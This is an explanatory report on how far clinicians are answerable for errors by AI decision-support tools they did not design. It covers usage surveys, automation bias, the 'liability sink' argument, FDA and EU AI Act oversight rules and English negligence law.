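# Clinicians' control over AI decisions, and their share of the responsibility for tools they did not design

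## What clinicians are asked to do with AI tools, and who else shapes the result

Hospitals and clinics use artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans, estimate a patient's risk of deteriorating, write up consultations and answer clinical questions. Most of these tools are decision support software, which gives a clinician a recommendation, risk score, flag or draft and leaves the decision to the clinician. The usual safeguard is to keep a clinician in the loop, which means a doctor, nurse or other clinician must review the AI output, and may reject it, before it affects care. That clinician rarely designed the tool and often did not choose it. Doctors, lawyers and regulators disagree about how much responsibility the clinician should bear for its mistakes.

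*Clinician in the loop*, a BMJ article by Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), describes an ordinary case. An endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and finds a nodule that looks like a benign cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious of cancer. If the endocrinologist accepts the flag, the patient may go through a biopsy and further care that does no good and could do harm. If the endocrinologist overrides the tool, meaning decides not to follow its output, they have to document the decision, reassure a worried patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the tool turns out to be right, the patient has a cancer that could have been caught earlier, and the endocrinologist faces a claim for the delay.

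After an unnecessary biopsy, the record also shows that the doctor's decision matched the AI tool's output, while after an override it shows that the doctor saw a warning and did not act on it.

The case doesn't establish who is right about the nodule. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in BMJ Digital Health & AI, cites studies in which AI alone did better on complex medical reasoning than people using the same AI. Those studies leave out much of clinical practice, as the article acknowledges, but they make it hard to assume that overriding the AI always corrects a mistake. Sometimes the clinician is wrong to override it, and has to decide without knowing whether this is one of those times.

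### Kinds of tool, and what checking means for each

The thyroid tool reads images. Radiologists use many such tools, and regulators treat them as medical device software. A clinician can check a flag directly by looking at the image again.

A risk score condenses many items from a patient's record into one number, such as the chance of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The number often concerns an event that has not happened yet, so clinicians cannot take the same kind of second look. Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that the scores used in emergency departments are often developed in-house and fall outside regulation.

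An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician checks against memory and signs. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US federal agency, points to the generation effect, which is people's tendency to retain information better when they produce it themselves than when they read it. A doctor who leaves the note to a scribe may remember less of the consultation, and so may find it harder to notice when the draft contains a wrong dose or a symptom the patient never mentioned.

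Other tools draft replies to patients' online portal messages, and the clinician edits and sends the drafts. Diagnostic chatbots answer clinicians' questions about what a patient might have or how to treat it. Generative tools like these are often general-purpose products that no medical regulator oversees. Across all these kinds of tool, AHRQ sees the clinician's role moving from decision-maker to reviewer, or "final filter".

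### How many clinicians use AI

Estimates of how many doctors use AI depend a good deal on the question asked. In January and February 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, gave physicians a list of 17 uses of AI and asked which ones they had brought into their practice. Of the 1,342 who answered, 72% picked at least one, 19% picked none and 9% were unsure what their practice offered, according to the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). The AMA added the unsure group to the users, and its press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, put the share of physicians who use AI at 81%. The 72% figure is the better measure of use. It was 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023, but in those years the list of uses was shorter and the AMA counted only completed questionnaires, so some of the rise may come from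 the change in method.

These physicians mostly check text. The most common use was summaries of research and standards of care, reported by 39%, up from 13% in 2024. Discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes were reported by 30%, visit notes and billing documentation by 28%, chart summaries by 28%, and draft replies to patients by 19%. Only 17% reported using AI for assistive diagnosis, the category closest to the thyroid tool.

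Several companies have run their own surveys. Doximity, an online network for US physicians, has published two, and the trade journalist Vaidya (2026) covers the newer one in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*. The publisher Elsevier (2026) surveyed doctors and nurses worldwide and reported the results in *Global study of clinicians by Elsevier finds nurses being left out*. TechTarget describes the make-up of that sample. Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns among clinicians, patients* covers a smaller US poll. Elsevier and Wolters Kluwer both sell clinical information products.

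| Survey | When | Who answered | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMA | January–February 2026 | 1,342 US physicians | 72% use at least one kind of tool |
| Doximity, earlier survey | March–April 2025 and November 2025–January 2026 | 3,151 US physicians | 54% use AI in practice, 37% at least daily |
| Doximity, newer survey | Published November 2026 | US physicians | More than half use AI daily |
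| Elsevier | December 2025–February 2026 | 2,065 physicians and 692 nurses in 118 countries | 57% of physicians and 41% of nurses |
| Wolters Kluwer | March 2026 | 355 US clinicians | Several times a day: 38% of physicians, 32% of nurses |

The surveys' wording differs too much for the table to show a trend, but daily use among US doctors has clearly become common, and nurses use AI less than doctors in every survey that includes both. Doximity headlined its November announcement with the finding that few physicians have clear rules for using AI.

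Usage records avoid the weaknesses of self-report. A study in the medical journal JAMA, by a team from Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital, examined how 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners used OpenEvidence, an AI platform that answers clinical questions. The platform had 355 monthly active users in January 2024 and 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. About 52% of the queries concerned clinical decisions, mostly treatment and management, and about 14% concerned diagnosis. Clinicians often asked about matters outside their own specialty, where help is most useful but they are least able to spot a wrong answer.

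### The people behind an output

Several other people and organisations shape a flag before the endocrinologist sees it. The developer chose the scans used to train the model and set the level of suspicion at which the tool raises a flag. A low setting misses fewer cancers but produces more false alarms, each of which a clinician has to deal with. A purchaser, usually a hospital or group practice, picked the product. The employer, often the same organisation, decides how long appointments last, who gets training and what a doctor must write down after an override. The organisation that puts a tool into use is called its deployer. Payers, meaning insurers and public health services, decide what they will reimburse, and some insurers use AI to make that decision. Regulators decide which tools need approval, and they have also shaped the clinician's role. Toro-Tobon and colleagues point out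 that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before these take effect.

Clinicians are mostly at the end of this chain and have little say over the rest of it. Only 23% of the physicians in the American Medical Association's survey own all or part of their practice, while 85% want a consulting role or responsibility when their practice adopts AI. Nurses appear to have even less influence. In Elsevier's survey, 41% of nurses said decisions about AI rarely or never reflect their views, whereas only 19% of physicians thought nurses went unheard.

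Good oversight of an AI tool requires conditions that a clinician cannot provide alone. Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, in *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, name four: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene. Knowledge depends largely on what the developer discloses, and the other three on the employer. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, expect review to become cursory approval when clinicians are short of time.

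Some faults are also hard to detect from one doctor's patients alone. Suppose a software update raises the share of harmless cysts that the thyroid tool flags from one in twenty to one in ten. A doctor who scans a few patients a day might not notice for months. The hospital or the developer, with thousands of results to compare, could notice within days. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* argues for sharing accountability with both, since either may be better placed than a doctor under time pressure to detect malfunctions at scale.

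Clinicians also vary in how much choice they have about using a tool. Required use means using a tool that an employer, payer or government imposes. Sometimes a formal rule requires it, as when a hospital orders its staff to use the sepsis score, or an insurer pays only for scans that an AI tool has read. A tool can also be imposed without a rule. If a clinic shortens its appointments on the assumption that a scribe will write the notes, a doctor who prefers to type them can do so only by working late. If the risk score sits at the top of every patient's record, clinicians can't avoid seeing it. A survey question about whether AI is mandatory will pick up formal rules but may miss these other cases.

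Anupam Jena, the JAMA study's corresponding author, contrasts the rapid growth of the chatbot OpenEvidence with electronic health records, which doctors took up slowly, and in earnest only after government regulation. A doctor who opens a chatbot on their own initiative has more control over whether to use it than one whose employer installed a risk score, but no more insight into how the tool works.

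### The burdens that come with the final say

The checking burden is the time, attention and documentation it takes a clinician to verify, correct or override AI outputs. It exists even when the output is perfect, because the clinician still has to check it. An override adds paperwork, as the thyroid case illustrates. Checking and paperwork need not take long for one patient, but the review *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* notes that clinicians typically look after several patients at once and make hundreds of decisions a day.

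Sustained vigilance is harder to measure and perhaps harder to bear. AHRQ warns that people monitor automated systems poorly, especially when the systems are highly reliable. Users learn to stop checking a tool that is almost always right, so improving the tool can reduce errors but make the remaining ones harder to catch.

Automation bias, a related failing, is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information shows that it is wrong. An endocrinologist who sees a plain cyst on the screen but orders a biopsy because the tool called it suspicious may be showing this bias. They may also be deliberately hedging against a lawsuit, and the two look alike from outside. Time pressure and heavy workloads make the bias more likely. AHRQ finds it ironic that hospitals often bring in AI to relieve busy staff, who may get that relief by reviewing less carefully. *The EU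 AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, sets the goal as "calibrated trust", which rules out both blind acceptance and reflexive dismissal.

The law might also hold a physician responsible as the final decision-maker who should have verified the tool's output, according to *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine*, a paper that takes diabetes as its example. A healthcare organisation might share liability if it deployed an unsafe tool or failed to train its staff, and a developer might be liable for a flawed system. When the AMA asked physicians to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI, clear liability frameworks ranked highest on average, and 31% of respondents put them first.

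If a patient is harmed after a clinician approved an AI tool's output, or overrode a correct one, the clinician may be distressed by that decision even if nobody files a claim.

### Final authority and shared liability

Accountability is the duty to explain and answer for a decision, whether or not anyone owes money. Liability is the legal obligation to compensate someone who has been harmed. The endocrinologist who skips the biopsy is accountable as soon as she makes that decision, and the patient, a colleague or the hospital may ask her to explain it. Liability arises only if harm follows and the law requires someone to pay for it, which could be the endocrinologist, the hospital, the developer or a combination of them.

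The *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* is the most prominent international statement of the profession's position. The World Medical Association (WMA), a federation of national medical associations, adopted it in Porto in October 2025. It requires a licensed physician to review all AI outputs, and keep final authority over them, before they shape clinical care. Final responsibility and accountability for diagnosis and therapy "must always lie with the physician". But the WMA wants clear legal rules that divide liability among the parties involved, including physicians, developers and healthcare organisations, in proportion to their roles in design, deployment and use, rather than assigning it to a single party by default.

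Distinguishing accountability from liability partly reconciles these positions, because the physician explains the decision and several parties pay if it goes wrong. But the World Medical Association does not keep the two apart. It always places final accountability with the physician, and then, under the heading of liability, calls for accountability that is "shared and proportional". Anyone who divides liability by role also has to decide how much weight to give the physician's final say. If it gets a lot of weight, most of the liability returns to the physician, whom critics then describe as a liability sink, a person who absorbs legal liability for a system's faults while having little control over the system. Giving it little weight makes it less clear what final responsibility means. Price (2026), in the legal paper *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, considers final physician responsibility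 a poor description of modern medical practice.

Other parts of the statement are in similar tension. The WMA wants physicians to review every output that shapes care, but it also wants to spare them unnecessary cognitive load. It accepts that AI may perform some well-defined tasks independently, provided a human remains accountable, which could leave someone answering for work that nobody checked. It opposes making AI use a condition of licensure, participation or reimbursement. That safeguard is aimed at formal requirements, but the WMA also asks for AI to be integrated seamlessly into existing workflows, which can make it harder to avoid. The statement gives no method for working out each party's share of liability.

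## Arguments for and against holding the clinician answerable

The World Medical Association gives physicians final responsibility but doesn't say when it would be fair to blame them. Smith, Birchley and Ives, in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making*, draw on earlier work in bioethics to argue that a person is responsible for a consequence only if they were free to act otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen it. In a clinic, foresight depends on what the clinician knows about the tool and how much time they have to think about its output. Freedom depends on having the authority to reject an output and a real option to refuse.

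### Testing the conditions in a clinic

Clinicians can recognise some faults in an AI tool more easily than others. Smith and colleagues discuss a model, never used on patients, that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. Hospitals had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked well, and the model learned to associate asthma with survival without accounting for that care. A doctor who trusted the score might send an asthmatic patient home. Smith and colleagues would divide the blame between doctor and developer, because doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous and this doctor could have caught the mistake.

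The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises a harder example from Price. An algorithm for detecting pneumonia on X-rays did well at the hospital where it was developed but failed at others, because it had learned to recognise features of the original building and equipment instead of signs of disease. A clinician could not discover this from a single X-ray, however much medicine they knew. Published information might not help either, since fewer than 5% of the AI systems that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2012 and 2020 disclosed the racial make-up of their data.

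Even an error that a clinician could recognise takes time to find. In *Comment on Chapters 1 and 4*, Price (2024) describes the clinician regulators tend to imagine as well trained and able to study the basis for each recommendation. A real clinician, short of time and tired of computer work, may just take the first item on a ranked list. If the schedule leaves no time to check the recommendation, even a knowledgeable clinician loses the chance to foresee the error.

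Clinicians nearly always have formal authority over decisions made with AI. National Health Service (NHS) guidance in England, for example, reserves the final decision for a healthcare professional. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare*, distinguish this authority from control, the immediate ability to intervene on a particular output. They propose, as a hypothesis for others to test, that doctors consider fewer alternatives when an AI tool produces a fluent diagnosis and plan before they have thought about the case. If they are right, a doctor can have full authority to override a tool but be less likely to think of a reason to do so.

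A clinician can refuse an AI tool by not using it at all, or by using it and rejecting its output. Smith and colleagues imagine a hospital that buys an AI system after the national body that advises the NHS on treatments says clinicians may use it. The doctor's insurer expects them to use it, and the patient asks for it. The doctor may still refuse, but each of these pressures makes refusing harder. The developer, by contrast, could simply have decided not to sell the system. If an employer requires the tool, the clinician can only reject its output.

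Overriding an AI system leads to what Smith and colleagues call a no-win dilemma, like the endocrinologist's in the thyroid case. Hospitals buy these systems because they can find what clinicians miss, then tell clinicians to double-check the results. If the system can't show its reasoning, a clinician who disagrees with it has no way to find out which of them is right.

Anyone, including the developer, can predict that some outputs will be wrong and that clinicians will miss a few of them, even if nobody can predict which outputs those will be. So the developer also meets the foreseeability condition, and warning users doesn't shift all the responsibility to them. Smith and colleagues still blame clinicians for reckless decisions and for following obviously dangerous advice. They also accept that their argument is weaker if systems can explain themselves in terms clinicians understand, though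 they doubt that explanations will keep up as systems grow more complex.

### The moral crumple zone

People often blame the operator for an automated system's failure even when the operator had limited control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology.

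Elish's cases come mainly from other industries. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, and the operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water. Newspapers blamed human error, but managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident and had kept the reactor running.

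In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to the crew. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. One of these two pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down, and the plane crashed, killing 228 people. American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that these sensors iced up and had begun replacing them, but it had not yet replaced the ones on this plane.

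Elish traces part of the problem to certification. An autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so if the plane then crashes, only the pilot can have failed. US rules also make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over it, and the World Medical Association says something similar about physicians.

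In Elish's main medical case, blame fell on the machine and its manufacturer rather than the operators. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiotherapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. The lawsuits were against the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no sign of a fault except patients' complaints of pain, and investigators had already blamed the manufacturer by the time the public heard about the accidents. At Three Mile Island and on Flight 447, by contrast, the operators saw alarms and responded wrongly. By that comparison, an endocrinologist who sees a suspicious flag on a thyroid scan is more likely to become a crumple zone than a nurse whose patient's sepsis score fails to rise when it should, because the endocrinologist appears to have had a chance to get it right.

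The article is about public blame, particularly in America, and not about who pays damages. Its cases illustrate a pattern, but we can't infer from them how common it is. Elish doesn't think operators should escape responsibility. She finds it reasonable to hold humans accountable, since machines can't answer to society, and notes that automation has made flying much safer. She objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error and seldom the designer's.

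### How a clinician becomes a liability sink

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, make a similar argument about legal liability in the NHS. Lawton runs clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, and he lists being "a potential liability sink" among his declared interests.

One argument against holding the clinician answerable starts from the usual design, in which the tool recommends a treatment, such as insulin for a patient with diabetes. Rejecting the recommendation largely means going back to practice without AI. The clinician may not know that the model is less accurate for some ethnic groups, and its output may make them doubt their own assessment. Yet NHS guidance says they may be legally accountable for the decision. Claims over defective products are difficult and expensive, so a patient who comes to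 harm will usually find it easier to sue the clinician and the employer than the developer, which leaves the clinician to absorb the liability.

The hospital usually pays the damages, but Lawton and colleagues argue that an employer's vicarious liability depends on a finding that the clinician was at fault. Clinicians also suffer after errors, whoever pays, and some develop depression or post-traumatic stress or die by suicide. Working out what went wrong can help them recover, but a clinician who can't find out why a model failed may learn only to distrust it. Lawton and colleagues expect many clinicians to turn such tools off. They base this argument on English law and on what is known about medical errors in general, and they don't cite figures on how many claims have involved AI.

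Lawton and colleagues propose two other designs. In the simpler one, the AI tool predicts what would happen under each treatment option, for example the patient's future blood test results or chance of a heart attack, but does not recommend an option. The clinician and patient discuss the predictions and decide together. In the more advanced design, the AI tool also talks with the patient, perhaps about their worries over injecting insulin, and then discusses the case with the clinician as a colleague from another specialty might.

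The clinician keeps the final decision in both designs. Lawton and colleagues think clinicians would more readily accept liability for a decision they understood and had really made. They also think reformed product liability law should treat a faulty prediction as a fault in a medical device and hold the producer liable.

Smith and colleagues doubt that replacing recommendations with probabilities changes much. Suppose the diabetes tool predicts that insulin will cut a patient's risk of a heart attack from 12% to 7%, when it will make no difference. A clinician would find that error no easier to spot than a bad recommendation. Showing probabilities does make more use of what clinicians know about their patients, and it may give them a little legal help, since there is no recommendation for them to have overridden.

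### Superhuman expectations

Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers (2025) discuss the psychological side of the same dilemma in *Calibrating AI Reliance*, a JAMA Health Forum commentary. In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx*, Myers describes the "almost superhuman" burden that AI tools place on doctors, who must neither trust bad guidance nor dismiss good guidance. Patil explains in Texas McCombs' *Guiding Doctors in the Age of AI* that the public already tends to credit doctors with extraordinary mental and moral capacities, and so may expect them to know every time whether to trust the tool. If the tool is wrong, people will blame the doctor, because the tool isn't a person.

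Patil and her co-authors predict that doctors in this position will second-guess themselves, burn out and make more mistakes. Patil says the team is extrapolating to doctors from general research in organisational behaviour that links self-doubt to poor decisions. She puts the onus on hospital administrators because regulation always lags behind technology. They could give doctors checklists for assessing AI outputs, track which uses of a tool turn out well and let doctors practise with it in simulations. These measures would help with errors that doctors can be trained to recognise, but not with a fault like the one in the X-ray algorithm.

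Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* that the mistake happens earlier, when policymakers decide to add a person at all. Policymakers fall into what they call the "MABA-MABA trap" when they respond to an algorithm's weaknesses by adding a human to the decision, assuming the combination will have the strengths of both. The name comes from old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

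People also disagree about what the human is there for. Designers may want the physician to make the system more accurate, while patients may want someone who puts their outcome first or protects their dignity. Physicians may want to stay in charge partly to keep their jobs and prestige. In an interview with Michigan Law, Price says that explaining a result kindly and double-checking its accuracy are different tasks, and that hospitals should specify which one they expect. Otherwise, a doctor may be blamed for failing at a task nobody assigned.

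### The case for one answerable clinician

A harmed patient needs someone to ask about what happened. Her doctor can explain, apologise and change what they do next, whereas the software's developers have never met her. A regulator can also stop a dangerous doctor from practising, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that software developers have no comparable professional regulator. *Beyond diagnostic accuracy*, a review of AI in gastroenterology, argues that an algorithm can't bear moral responsibility because it has neither moral agency nor intentions. The review concludes that ultimate responsibility should stay with healthcare professionals and their institutions, however the technology develops.

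Much of the profession appears to agree that clinicians should be answerable. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 papers, found 27 that dealt with accountability and 13 that kept responsibility with the clinician. Only two drew attention to the growing influence of vendors and workflow designers on the decisions. In *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, a British interview study, most participants thought clinicians should ultimately bear responsibility for patient outcomes. Many of the people who would carry the responsibility therefore accept it in principle, though their agreement doesn't settle what is fair.

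The clinician also has information that the software lacks. A patient may have told only the nurse that they stopped taking a drug, or may fear an operation more than the disease. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that the legal test is what a reasonable human decision-maker could grasp and act on, not which decision-maker is right more often. A tool that does better on average can still systematically harm a minority group. Berz wants the clinician to remain legally accountable so that somebody has the standing to depart from the tool's recommendation. This also protects doctors, because they aren't automatically negligent when they decline to follow a more accurate machine.

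Holding clinicians answerable gives them a reason to check an AI tool's output. A doctor who would face no consequences for a wrong dose in an AI scribe's note has less reason to read the note closely. Fotheringham and Smith (2024) criticise the current law in *Accidental injustice*, but accept that negligence liability deters unduly risky behaviour and gives injured patients a route to compensation.

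If responsibility is spread among enough people, it may end up with nobody. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who called this "the problem of many hands" and used the Therac-25 as an example. So many programmers and executives had contributed to the machine that it was hard to see what any of them was responsible for. Smith and colleagues concede that tracing a harmful output to one technologist would be nearly impossible. Holding a single named clinician answerable avoids that search, even if the clinician's control is imperfect.

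Doctors have also always acted on advice from others, and part of their responsibility is to spot bad advice. Smith and colleagues reply that a doctor can question a human colleague, who reasons from the same information, but can't question an AI tool in this way. Doctors can't question a blood analyser either, but they rely on one every day. Still, if an analyser gives a false reading that no doctor could have recognised, it is natural to hold the laboratory or the manufacturer responsible, and critics of the present arrangement want much the same for AI.

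### Dividing responsibility and pooling risk

Most of these points support requiring a clinician to explain the decision, but they give less support to making that clinician the main person who pays or the only one at fault. A doctor's knowledge of the patient is a good reason to hold them to account for ignoring a drug allergy, but not for a fault in the training data. *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority* would allocate accountability by control and role, and would not blame clinicians for the internal workings of models they didn't develop, deploy, control or audit. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* divides the work similarly, with developers documenting a tool's limits and validating updates, healthcare organisations evaluating and monitoring it locally, and clinicians interpreting its output for the patient in front of them.

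This works well for the X-ray algorithm, where the fault lay with the developer or with a hospital that hadn't tested the tool on its own patients. It works less well for the pneumonia score, where the model was wrong and the doctor should have noticed.

The argument from incentives is also limited, because fear of blame can make clinicians look harder but can't help them find errors that looking wouldn't reveal. In those cases, it encourages needless biopsies or refusal to use tools that would help patients. Developers also need incentives. Fotheringham and Smith point out that developers profit when a product succeeds but don't currently share the risk when it fails, which weakens their reason to put safety first.

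Smith and Fotheringham (2020), writing in *Medical Law International*, proposed that clinicians and software companies pool the risk of using AI through insurance, which would compensate an injured patient quickly, without a negligence claim. Nobody would need to find the programmer responsible for the faulty output. Smith's doctoral thesis, *Artificial intelligence use in clinical decision-making* (2022), adds that pooling would let companies accept responsibility proactively for their influence on clinicians' decisions.

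Fotheringham and Smith argue that courts can't create such a scheme by themselves, so Parliament would have to legislate. They point to two British precedents. A 2006 law made those responsible for asbestos exposure jointly liable for mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, and a 2018 law made insurers the first to pay after accidents involving automated vehicles.

Pooling deals with compensation better than with the other problems. Insurers would need data on how often each tool causes harm, and little exists for new tools. Premiums would have to depend on each product's record, because a uniform premium would give a careless company no more reason to improve than it has now. A patient who received money quickly might still want to know why the harm happened, so the clinician's duty to explain would have to remain.

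### The arithmetic of checking every output

Dividing liability doesn't settle how much a clinician should check. Each error caught takes more checking time as errors become rarer. In an invented example, a tool produces 1,000 outputs, 3% of them wrong, and a clinician spends a minute checking each output and catches 60% of the errors. That works out to about 56 minutes of checking per error caught. If the error rate falls to 0.3% and nothing else changes, the figure rises to about 556 minutes.

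| Invented example: 1,000 outputs | 3% wrong | 0.3% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 30 | 3 |
| Errors caught | 18 | 1.8 on average |
| Errors that pass | 12 | 1.2 on average |
| Total checking time | 16 hours 40 minutes | 16 hours 40 minutes |
| Checking time per error caught | about 56 minutes | about 9 hours 15 minutes |

With the better tool, fewer patients come to harm, but each error caught takes ten times as much checking time. Whether nine hours is worth spending depends on the error, since it is justified for a missed cancer but not for a misspelt street name in a clinic letter. The 60% catch rate is also an assumption, and experiments on real clinicians give varying rates. If people grow less vigilant as a tool improves and catch only 30% of the rarer errors, each catch takes over 18 hours.

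The table also leaves out any harm done by checking. Suppose the clinician wrongly overrides 2% of the correct outputs. At the 3% error rate, this adds about 19 mistakes while catching 18. At 0.3%, it adds about 20 and catches fewer than two, so patients would be better off without the check unless the errors caught are much more serious than the ones introduced. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a 2026 JAMA essay, disputes the common view that physicians working with AI will provide the best care. Its authors include investors, who stand to gain if AI can work alone. The example shows how they could be right about some tasks, but identifying those tasks requires measuring how often clinicians wrongly override correct outputs.

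So universal checking makes most sense where errors are fairly common or very serious, and where a clinician can recognise them on sight. Elsewhere it would be better to concentrate the effort. Suppose a hospital could pick out 200 of the 1,000 outputs that contained 24 of the 30 errors. Checking only those would take 3 hours 20 minutes and catch about 14 errors, or roughly 14 minutes of checking per error caught. About 16 errors would pass instead of 12, and the hospital would be choosing to accept that increase.

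The Regulatory Review describes Price's longer-term proposal, in which regulators would evaluate some AI systems as independent tools and experts would audit random samples of their work. Price's reason is partly access to care, since a tool that can do an ophthalmologist's job but needs an ophthalmologist to check it is no use in a town without one. Audits don't protect each patient as a clinician's check might. They also need large samples, because at an error rate of 0.3%, a random sample of 100 outputs would usually contain no errors.

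The Society of General Internal Medicine, which represents US physicians, rejects the supervisor's role more broadly. In its position statement, *Recommendations for Clinicians, Technologists, and Healthcare Organizations*, the society says that doctors should not have to question the accuracy of generative AI any more than pilots should have to question their GPS. This is a reasonable goal for designers, but the same statement describes generative AI's errors and omissions as serious weaknesses, and Flight 447 crashed after instruments that pilots normally trust had failed.

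In the first example, the clinician checked every output, as instructed, and still missed 12 errors. In a lawsuit over any one of them, the error may look obvious, and the 18 catches won't be part of the case. But a hospital that knows the catch rate can predict roughly 12 misses before the clinician starts work, and has decided to run the service that way.

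## What regulation and liability law now assign to the clinician

Regulators rely on clinicians to catch an AI tool's mistakes before they reach a patient, and a tool can reach the market partly because a clinician is able to check it. Under liability law, which developed separately, that clinician can later lose a lawsuit if a court finds that they did not take reasonable care in checking.

### When the FDA leaves the checking to the clinician

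In the United States, whether the FDA regulates a tool can depend on a clinician's ability to review it. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets that law. The current version, dated 29 January, replaced one issued 23 days earlier.

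Software falls outside the definition if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing. It must work from medical information, such as symptoms, individual test results and published guidelines. It must offer recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing their judgement. Its maker must intend the professional to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

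The thyroid tool fails the first criterion because the guidance counts finding the size, shape or location of a suspected nodule as image analysis. It remains a medical device however easily the endocrinologist can check its flag by looking at the image again. A program that reads only the radiologist's written findings, and drafts a summary with a suggested diagnosis for the radiologist to finalise, can avoid FDA oversight. The agency therefore always oversees tools that flag findings on images, but does not oversee some text tools whose mistakes may be harder to see.

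The FDA doesn't intend to regulate a score that predicts future heart trouble from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it oversees the same score if the score predicts an event in the next 24 hours. A sepsis warning looks more like the 24-hour score. The FDA also now tolerates software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This leaves the clinician with less to compare the recommendation with than a list would.

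On the fourth criterion, Katten's law firm summary, *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, advises developers who want to avoid device regulation to invest in labelling and screens that support independent judgement. That should help clinicians, but the criterion concerns what the software is intended to enable, so a product can meet it even in a clinic where nobody has time to read the basis for a recommendation.

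Developers therefore have a commercial reason to keep a clinician involved in decisions. Lawton and colleagues describe a similar incentive in Britain, where developers can bring a system to market faster and more cheaply by presenting it as support for a clinician's diagnosis. In the US, the FDA does not assess an exempt tool's accuracy before clinicians use it, so more depends on the clinician's review and on any testing the hospital has done.

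### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

Berz explains that the European Union's AI Act classes an AI medical device as high-risk if device law already requires an outside body to assess it. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Developers must also supply instructions covering the system's accuracy, how they tested it and what might make it less accurate.

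The hospital, as deployer, must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor how the system performs, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. These duties cover much of what van de Sande and colleagues thought meaningful oversight requires, although the Act sets no minimum time for checking an output. Berz also criticises the transparency rules for often leaving out the clinicians who use the systems.

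The duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices such as the thyroid tool. The Act as adopted in 2024 set a general start date of 2 August 2026 and a later one, 2 August 2027, for AI in medical devices and other regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the later date to August 2028.

### The reasonable doctor in English law

A patient who sues a clinician for negligence in England must prove that the clinician owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of care the law expects of a reasonably competent clinician in the circumstances, and so caused foreseeable harm. A doctor owes patients a duty whether or not the doctor uses AI, so most disputes will be about the standard of care and what caused the harm.

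Two cases define the standard for doctors. In *Bolam* (1957), a patient was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy, which his doctors had given without relaxant drugs or restraints to control the convulsions. Doctors disagreed about whether to use these precautions. The patient lost because a responsible body of medical opinion accepted what his doctors had done. In *Bolitho* (1997), a child died after nobody intubated him. The doctor also won, but the court added that the medical opinion supporting a doctor must have a logical basis. Berz notes that courts have since used this requirement to rule against doctors, including where failing to refer a patient for available diagnostic tests was indefensible because there was a small chance of serious harm.

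According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, a court would ask whether a clinician's decision to rely on an AI tool, or to reject it, was logical and whether a responsible body of doctors would support it. Under this test, neither the doctor's opinion nor the tool's is automatically better. The firm thinks a clinician who took no reasonable steps to confirm the AI's advice would probably be liable if it was wrong. It also thinks courts may expect less second-guessing as evidence of the tools' competence grows.

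English courts have decided very few claims about AI. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a government-backed group chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement on how existing law would apply to such claims. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted the statement. It isn't binding, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *AI and liability* (2026), expects courts to consider it and probably find it persuasive.

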